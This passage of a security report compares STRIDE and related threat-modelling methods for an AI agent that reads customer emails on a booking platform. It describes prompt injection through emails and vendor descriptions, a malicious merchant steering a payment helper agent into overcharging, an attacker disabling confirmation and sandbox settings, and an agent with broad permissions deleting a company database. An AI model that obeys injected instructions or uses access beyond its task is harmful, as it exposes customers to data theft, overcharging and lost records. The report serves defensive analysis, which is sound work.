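A successful test proves that the path exists in that version of the system. If a test fails, a different attack might still work, so the developer should record the failure as evidence for a lower likelihood and leave the path in the grid.

### Changes that require a new check

Ghosh and colleagues note that updates to models, tools and code can make an assessment obsolete soon after a team finishes it. Most changes affect only certain rows, columns or exclusions, so the developer doesn't have to redo the whole grid after each one.

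| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New tool | Every row, since any text the agent reads might now make it use the tool; add a column if the tool makes a new harm possible |
| Broader permission for an existing tool or token | Every exclusion that relied on the old limit |
| New data source or messaging channel | Add a row and decide all its cells |
| New or updated extension | The extension code row, including who now maintains the code |
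| New model or model version | Attack tests, likelihood ratings and written assumptions about the supplier |
| Sandbox, approved senders or another security setting | Every path whose score relies on that setting |
| New type of customer or service | Threat sources and impact ratings; add a column for any new loss |
| Newly published attack technique | Every row where someone could use it |

Broader permissions are the easiest of these changes to overlook because, unlike a new messaging channel, they don't add a row of empty cells to the grid. The grid still shows 100 percent coverage, although some of its exclusions are now false. If the developer gives the support agent a database password to speed up one job, they need to reconsider every exclusion that relied on the agent not having one. A text search will find these exclusions if the developer wrote down the fact each one relied on.

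An attacker may also change the agent's settings. In the one-click attack on OpenClaw that MITRE describes, an intruder could turn off the requirement for user confirmation and run commands outside the sandbox. The developer should keep a copy of the approved settings where the agent can't edit it, and regularly compare the current settings with that copy.

Some changes happen without the developer doing anything, such as a supplier updating a model or an extension getting a new maintainer. The developer therefore needs a fixed schedule as well as a list of triggers. Rerunning the attack tests monthly and reviewing the full grid twice a year would be a reasonable start for a business of this size.

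## How the combined approach compares with STRIDE

Keeping a coverage grid up to date is a lot of work for a one-person business, and STRIDE looks quicker. Many security staff already know the checklist, and a team can start as soon as it has a data flow diagram, without first asking the owner about possible losses. The combined approach is worth the extra work only if it finds threats that STRIDE would miss or is better at identifying serious threats.

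### STRIDE per element

In the variant called STRIDE per element, the team considers, for each part of the diagram, only the threat types that usually apply to that kind of part. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a business-intelligence system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. Its diagram has 46 elements, which yield 166 candidate threats.

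| Element | Threat types to consider | Number in the system | Candidate threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 | 4 |
| Process | All six | 10 | 60 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 27 | 81 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 7 | 21 |
| Total | | 46 | 166 |

The total rises to 173 if the team also checks data stores for repudiation. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) marks that combination with a question mark in its mapping table.

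Each candidate is only a question, such as whether someone could tamper with a particular flow, and the list doesn't show which answers would matter to the business. The teams that Tuma and colleagues observed could analyse a threat thoroughly in about five minutes when they were concentrating. At that rate, 166 candidates would take nearly 14 hours. Teams save time by copying a threat to similar elements, such as every unencrypted flow.

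On the booking platform, a routine support job involves two outside parties (the customer and Claude), four processes (the email plugin, gateway, shell tool and message tool), the production database and ten data flows. That makes 61 candidates for a single email. These are some of the threats the developer would probably find:

| Element | Threat type | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Spoofing | A stranger forges a customer's address and asks about that customer's booking |
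| Customer | Repudiation | A customer denies having asked for a cancellation |
| Incoming email | Denial of service | Someone floods the support address |
| Email plugin | Elevation of privilege | An attachment exploits a flaw in the plugin and runs commands on the workstation |
| Shell tool | Elevation of privilege | The tool can run commands that support work doesn't need |
| Production database | Information disclosure | Someone copies the customer records |

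The forged address is a useful find because the attack needs no hidden instructions. It also defeats a control suggested earlier, a database account that shows only the records of the customer who wrote the email, if the software identifies customers by their email address. MATRA's questions about confidentiality, integrity and availability don't directly prompt the developer to consider repudiation either. Because STRIDE treats the email plugin as a separate program, the developer might also notice the malicious extension code that is missing from MATRA's published attack trees.

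Prompt injection is harder to find with STRIDE. The customer is entitled to send an email, and nobody alters it on the way, so neither spoofing nor tampering obviously applies. Nagaraja and Bahsi classify prompt injection as tampering in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, and list it both in the flow from the user and in the language model itself. This helped them see that one team could filter the input while another trained the model to refuse it. But they already knew about prompt injection from MITRE ATLAS and OWASP, so they used STRIDE to record the threat, not to find it. They also had to add excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more power than its job requires, because ATLAS had no direct equivalent.

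The STRIDE results also depend on how the developer draws Claude in the diagram. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran their model on their own infrastructure and drew it as a process, to which STRIDE applies all six threat types. They say they would have drawn a model reached through an API as an outside party, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. The booking developer reaches Claude through an API, so under that rule the component that would follow instructions in a malicious email has one of the shortest threat lists in the diagram. The developer should still draw Claude as a process, which adds only four candidate threats.

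### The case against STRIDE alone

Even if the developer finds every threat in the table, the list doesn't show how they connect. A hidden instruction in an email, a query that reads customer records and a message that sends those records out could appear under three different elements, each with a modest rating.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, demonstrate an attack that depends on such a chain. They studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI shopping agents pay with the user's signed authorisation. In the attack, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50. A helper agent should raise an alarm if the proposed authorisation exceeds that limit, but a new version of its prompt lets it accept a higher limit when the context seems to justify one. A malicious merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom",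 and its pricing tool returns a range up to $80. The helper raises no alarm, the user approves the request, and the merchant charges $80.

All the signatures are valid, and the attack fails if any of the three weaknesses is missing. A team using STRIDE per element could find all three and still not realise that together they let a merchant overcharge customers. A team that started with the business impact "customers pay more than they agreed to" would have a reason to look for the connection.

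STRIDE also deals poorly with harmful actions that the system permits. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a guide from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, uses the example of an agent that books the cheapest flights for a company's employees. The agent might choose the wrong San Jose, or book next year's flight because it costs less. Nobody has spoofed an identity or gained a privilege in either case. The mistaken cancellation of paid bookings is the same kind of failure, since the developer asked for a cancellation and the agent had permission to change the database.

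Bishop Fox attributes the difficulty to STRIDE's assumption that each component has a fixed role. An agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and a component that one part of the system trusts may be a threat to another. The consultancy suggests treating agents as potential insider threats and recommends supplementing STRIDE with MAESTRO, a framework by the AI researcher Ken Huang. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the other agents and services around it. Bishop Fox sells threat modelling, but the developer can check its argument against the booking diagram.

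STRIDE teams usually rank their threats after finding them, when they have already spent time on the minor ones. The ranking also depends heavily on who does it. At a truck manufacturer with experienced security staff, 73 percent of the STRIDE team's priority ratings matched those of Tuma and colleagues. At a smaller firm whose staff were new to security, only 32 percent did, and the researchers lowered half of that team's ratings. Asking the owner about losses beforehand could help a team like that, although the researchers didn't test this.

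### Replies in STRIDE's favour

STRIDE is easy to learn. After five hours of training, the smaller firm's STRIDE team found 40 correct threats in seven hours, and about three quarters of the threats it reported were correct. A beginner would be unlikely to do as well with full PASTA, which draws on attack data, vulnerability records and penetration tests.

A team can also use STRIDE inside a combined analysis. A STRIDE finding describes something an attacker could do to one component, so it fits naturally at the end of a branch in an attack tree. TRACE uses STRIDE to find and rank threats, then draws trees for the worst of them. The booking developer could similarly choose a harm, such as stolen records, then apply STRIDE only to the elements that the records pass through.

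Several researchers have adapted the checklist itself to AI. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, give each of the six types a new meaning. (Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe an older extension by Mauri and Damiani, also called STRIDE-AI, which starts from the assets of a machine-learning system.)

| STRIDE type | Meaning in the 2026 STRIDE-AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to a well-known model and records users' code |
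| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants a hidden trigger in training data |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Someone disables the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries reconstruct patient data from a medical model |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially designed inputs use as much energy and time as possible |
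| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt makes the model ignore its safety training |

These new meanings should supplement the originals, because a developer who replaced ordinary spoofing with model impersonation would miss the threat of a forged customer address. Most of the new meanings also concern the model itself, but much of the danger to the booking platform comes from what Claude can do with the developer's tools.

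After applying the table, the team draws attack trees and multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. The impact scale refers to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a team could score impact without asking the owner about losses.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They ran 50 adversarial prompts three times each, and the attacks succeeded 80 percent of the time. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails to separate them from instructions, the rate fell to 15 percent. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, it fell from 75 to 10 percent. (Some of the published rates don't correspond to a whole number of the 30 runs in each category, so they are probably rounded.)

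The result is encouraging for those two defences, at least against this set of prompts. It doesn't show that STRIDE-AI finds more threats than ordinary STRIDE, because no other team analysed the same chatbot with a different method.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six threat types and adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. This is a simple way to fix the most obvious gap, since a developer who had never heard of prompt injection would still have to consider it when examining Claude. But developers still apply the seventh type to one element at a time, so it doesn't connect an email to the loss of a database.

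Bandara and colleagues also automate the analysis. Several image-reading models each examine the system diagram, and a language model combines their findings. The researchers trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 artificially generated examples. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards, it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use. The researchers conclude that ASTRIDE makes threat identification significantly more accurate, but their evidence consists of sample outputs and training curves rather than counts of correct and missed threats. The curves also show signs of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and may do worse on new ones.

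### Three methods on a small firm's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three threat modelling methods for AI on the business-intelligence system. They chose them from eight they had found in a literature search:

- a framework for AI offered as a service, which lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets
- ADMIn, which attaches known attacks to datasets, models and inputs
- ThreatFinderAI, which suggests threats from its catalogue

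The researchers did the analyses themselves, focusing on four processes that use AI and the data flowing in and out of them. They then checked the results against OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications. One of the ten, weaknesses in the searchable databases that some AI systems use, didn't apply to this system.

| OWASP category | STRIDE-based framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
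| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Categories covered | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

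The STRIDE-based framework did not identify prompt injection in a system whose main function is to read emails from outside the company. Even together, the three methods would have left five categories uncovered. Excessive agency is the most worrying of these for anyone running an agent, because it includes the kind of broad permission that let an agent delete PocketOS's database.

These results don't show whether adding the owner's view, as the combined approach does, would have revealed more threats, because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues don't report using ThreatFinderAI's step for linking threats to business impacts. They compared the threats that each method identified, which shows how well ThreatFinderAI's catalogue covers OWASP's categories. The researchers also assigned the threats to those categories themselves and left out doubtful matches, which may have lowered the scores. Their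 focus on the AI processes may have made supply-chain problems harder to notice, although they say that none of the three methods had explicit ways to represent an AI supply chain.

Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average score on all seven questions, including how well it identified AI threats and how much effort it would take to use regularly. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology. The developers asked for templates, a short training session and a connection to their work-tracking system.

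The seven raters rated a report about the methods but did not use the methods themselves, so their views on effort are predictions. The report also included the OWASP comparison, which may have influenced their ratings.

### Five STRIDE runs on a payments protocol

Aviv and colleagues made a more direct comparison with STRIDE. They had already compiled a catalogue of 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol with the help of MAESTRO. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to write a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways to set up the protocol. The runs produced 124 threat descriptions in total.

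Another language model compared every threat in the catalogue with all 124 descriptions. A full match had to cover the affected component, the action, its effect and any relevant conditions. A partial match covered the main failure but missed or generalised a protocol-specific detail. The researchers checked the proposed matches and downgraded one from full to partial.

| Type of threat | Full match | Partial match | Missed | Total |
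|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment differs from what the user intended | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| The wrong party appears to have authorised something | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| The system trusts illegitimate software or services | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Transaction data is reused or inconsistent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Nobody can establish who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT found 32 of the 48 threats (67 percent) at least partly, but only 19 (40 percent) in full. It did best on false authorisation, finding eight of nine threats, as expected from a checklist that starts with spoofing. It did worst on accountability, finding three of seven, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six types. Many of the accountability threats depend on details of the protocol, such as a marketplace's identity hiding the seller who set the terms. All 124 descriptions from the STRIDE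 runs matched something in the catalogue, so the runs added no new threats.

Aviv and colleagues compiled the catalogue used as the answer key, which favours their own analysis. They also put far more work into it than into the five automated runs, so the gap reflects differences in effort as well as method. They ran the tool only once per setup, with GPT-5.3, and a newer model or repeated runs might find more. On the other hand, both analyses used the same description of the protocol's stages and security properties, which may have made them agree more than they otherwise would.

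STRIDE-GPT may also have missed fewer than 16 threats. Two outside reviewers confirmed that the 16 were valid and didn't duplicate any of the 32 it had found. But the researchers checked only the proposed matches, so they didn't verify the language model's judgement that none of the 124 descriptions covered those 16.

For the booking developer, the main limitation is that the catalogue didn't come from business impact either. It includes attackers' goals, such as an unauthorised payment, but nobody asked a merchant or a bank which losses it couldn't accept. The study is good evidence that one automated use of STRIDE can miss threats in an agent system, but it doesn't show that starting from harms would have found them.

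### Experiments with people

STRIDE was missing threats before it was applied to AI agents. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) evaluated STRIDE with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise the study as finding that STRIDE takes a fair amount of time and often leaves threats undiscovered. A team can therefore apply the checklist to the whole diagram and still have an incomplete list of threats.

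Changing the order in which a team works through the diagram doesn't clearly help. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 master's students analysed a home monitoring system. Some used STRIDE per element, and others used STRIDE per interaction, which considers each exchange between two elements. The researchers found no significant difference in the teams' productivity or accuracy, but they couldn't show that the variants were equivalent. Both groups found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of the other four types.

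The study by Tuma and colleagues comes closest to testing the business view. They compared ordinary STRIDE, which they call risk-last because the team ranks threats at the end, with a risk-first version called eSTRIDE. An eSTRIDE team first identifies the assets and rates the importance of each one's confidentiality, integrity and availability. It then traces only the assets with at least one high rating, from origin to destination, and skips threat types that don't affect the highly rated properties.

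For example, the truck manufacturer was analysing an app that installs software updates on a vehicle. If an update's integrity matters greatly but its confidentiality and availability don't, the team can skip information disclosure and denial of service. The team still considers spoofing and elevation of privilege, because these can threaten any of the three properties.

At each firm, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system. The second firm develops and tests technology for self-driving vehicles, and its teams analysed a test platform.

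| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving firm, STRIDE | Self-driving firm, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Incorrect or too vague | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Time spent | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
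| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats, although both methods produced correct threats at about the same rate. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team's advantage came partly from working longer. It found about 1.5 high-priority threats per hour, compared with about 1.0 for the STRIDE team. The gap was wider at the self-driving firm, at 2.6 per hour compared with 0.9. The eSTRIDE teams didn't find their first serious threats any sooner, because they had to rate the assets before looking for threats.

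*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study that covers only the truck maker, suggests why the STRIDE team there had so many threats rejected. The team described one of them as "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team worked out how an attacker could collect the same data and what they could then do with it. At least one of the STRIDE team's vague entries corresponded to a high-priority threat that the eSTRIDE team had described properly, so better notes alone would have narrowed the gap.

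There are other reasons for caution. The researchers who decided which threats were high-priority had also invented eSTRIDE, though they checked doubtful cases with staff at the firms. Each firm had only one team per method, so a single perceptive member could have made much of the difference. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team also had four members, while the STRIDE team had three.

At the self-driving firm, the two teams found 58 different correct threats between them, but had only 14 in common. The STRIDE team missed 11 high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team found, and the eSTRIDE team missed two that the STRIDE team found. This small overlap fits NIST's advice to repeat an analysis from a second starting point. However, two teams using the same method might also have produced quite different lists, and the study included no such pair.

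Tuma and colleagues also noticed that some high-priority threats in both systems were at the edges, where outside parties and data stores met the rest of the system. They suggest working inwards from there, partly because a chained attack usually starts at an edge. This would add something close to a search of the entry points to the method they tested, which starts from important assets.

None of these studies isolates the effect of combining the two perspectives. eSTRIDE adds asset priorities to STRIDE but has no separate list of entry points and no attack trees. Neither of the two automotive systems was an AI agent. A fair test would give many teams the same agent, threat catalogue and number of hours. Some teams would start from entry points, some from harms, and the rest would use both starting points. People who didn't know which method each team had used would judge the results, including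 whether the teams had found accidents as well as attacks.

### When STRIDE alone is enough

Bishop Fox gives one case where STRIDE is enough. In the simplest version of its flight-booking system, the AI looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles in an internal database. It makes no decisions and contacts no outside services, so replacing it with an ordinary program would barely change the threats. That conclusion also assumes that no outsider can write to the database, because a vendor who can edit its own description could include instructions for the AI.

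On the booking platform, the developer could reasonably use STRIDE alone for the customer login page or the reporting dashboard, as long as no language model reads their data and acts on it. The same goes for a tool that summarises the developer's own notes and can't send messages, change records or spend much money. In each case, the developer should still ask which threats would hurt the business most, because STRIDE doesn't rank them.

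OpenClaw needs more than that because it reads strangers' emails and can change the only authoritative copy of the bookings. If the developer has only one afternoon, the eSTRIDE results suggest choosing the two or three worst losses, following the relevant data through the diagram, and applying STRIDE only along those routes. The developer should then ask what Claude could do by mistake with the permissions it already has.
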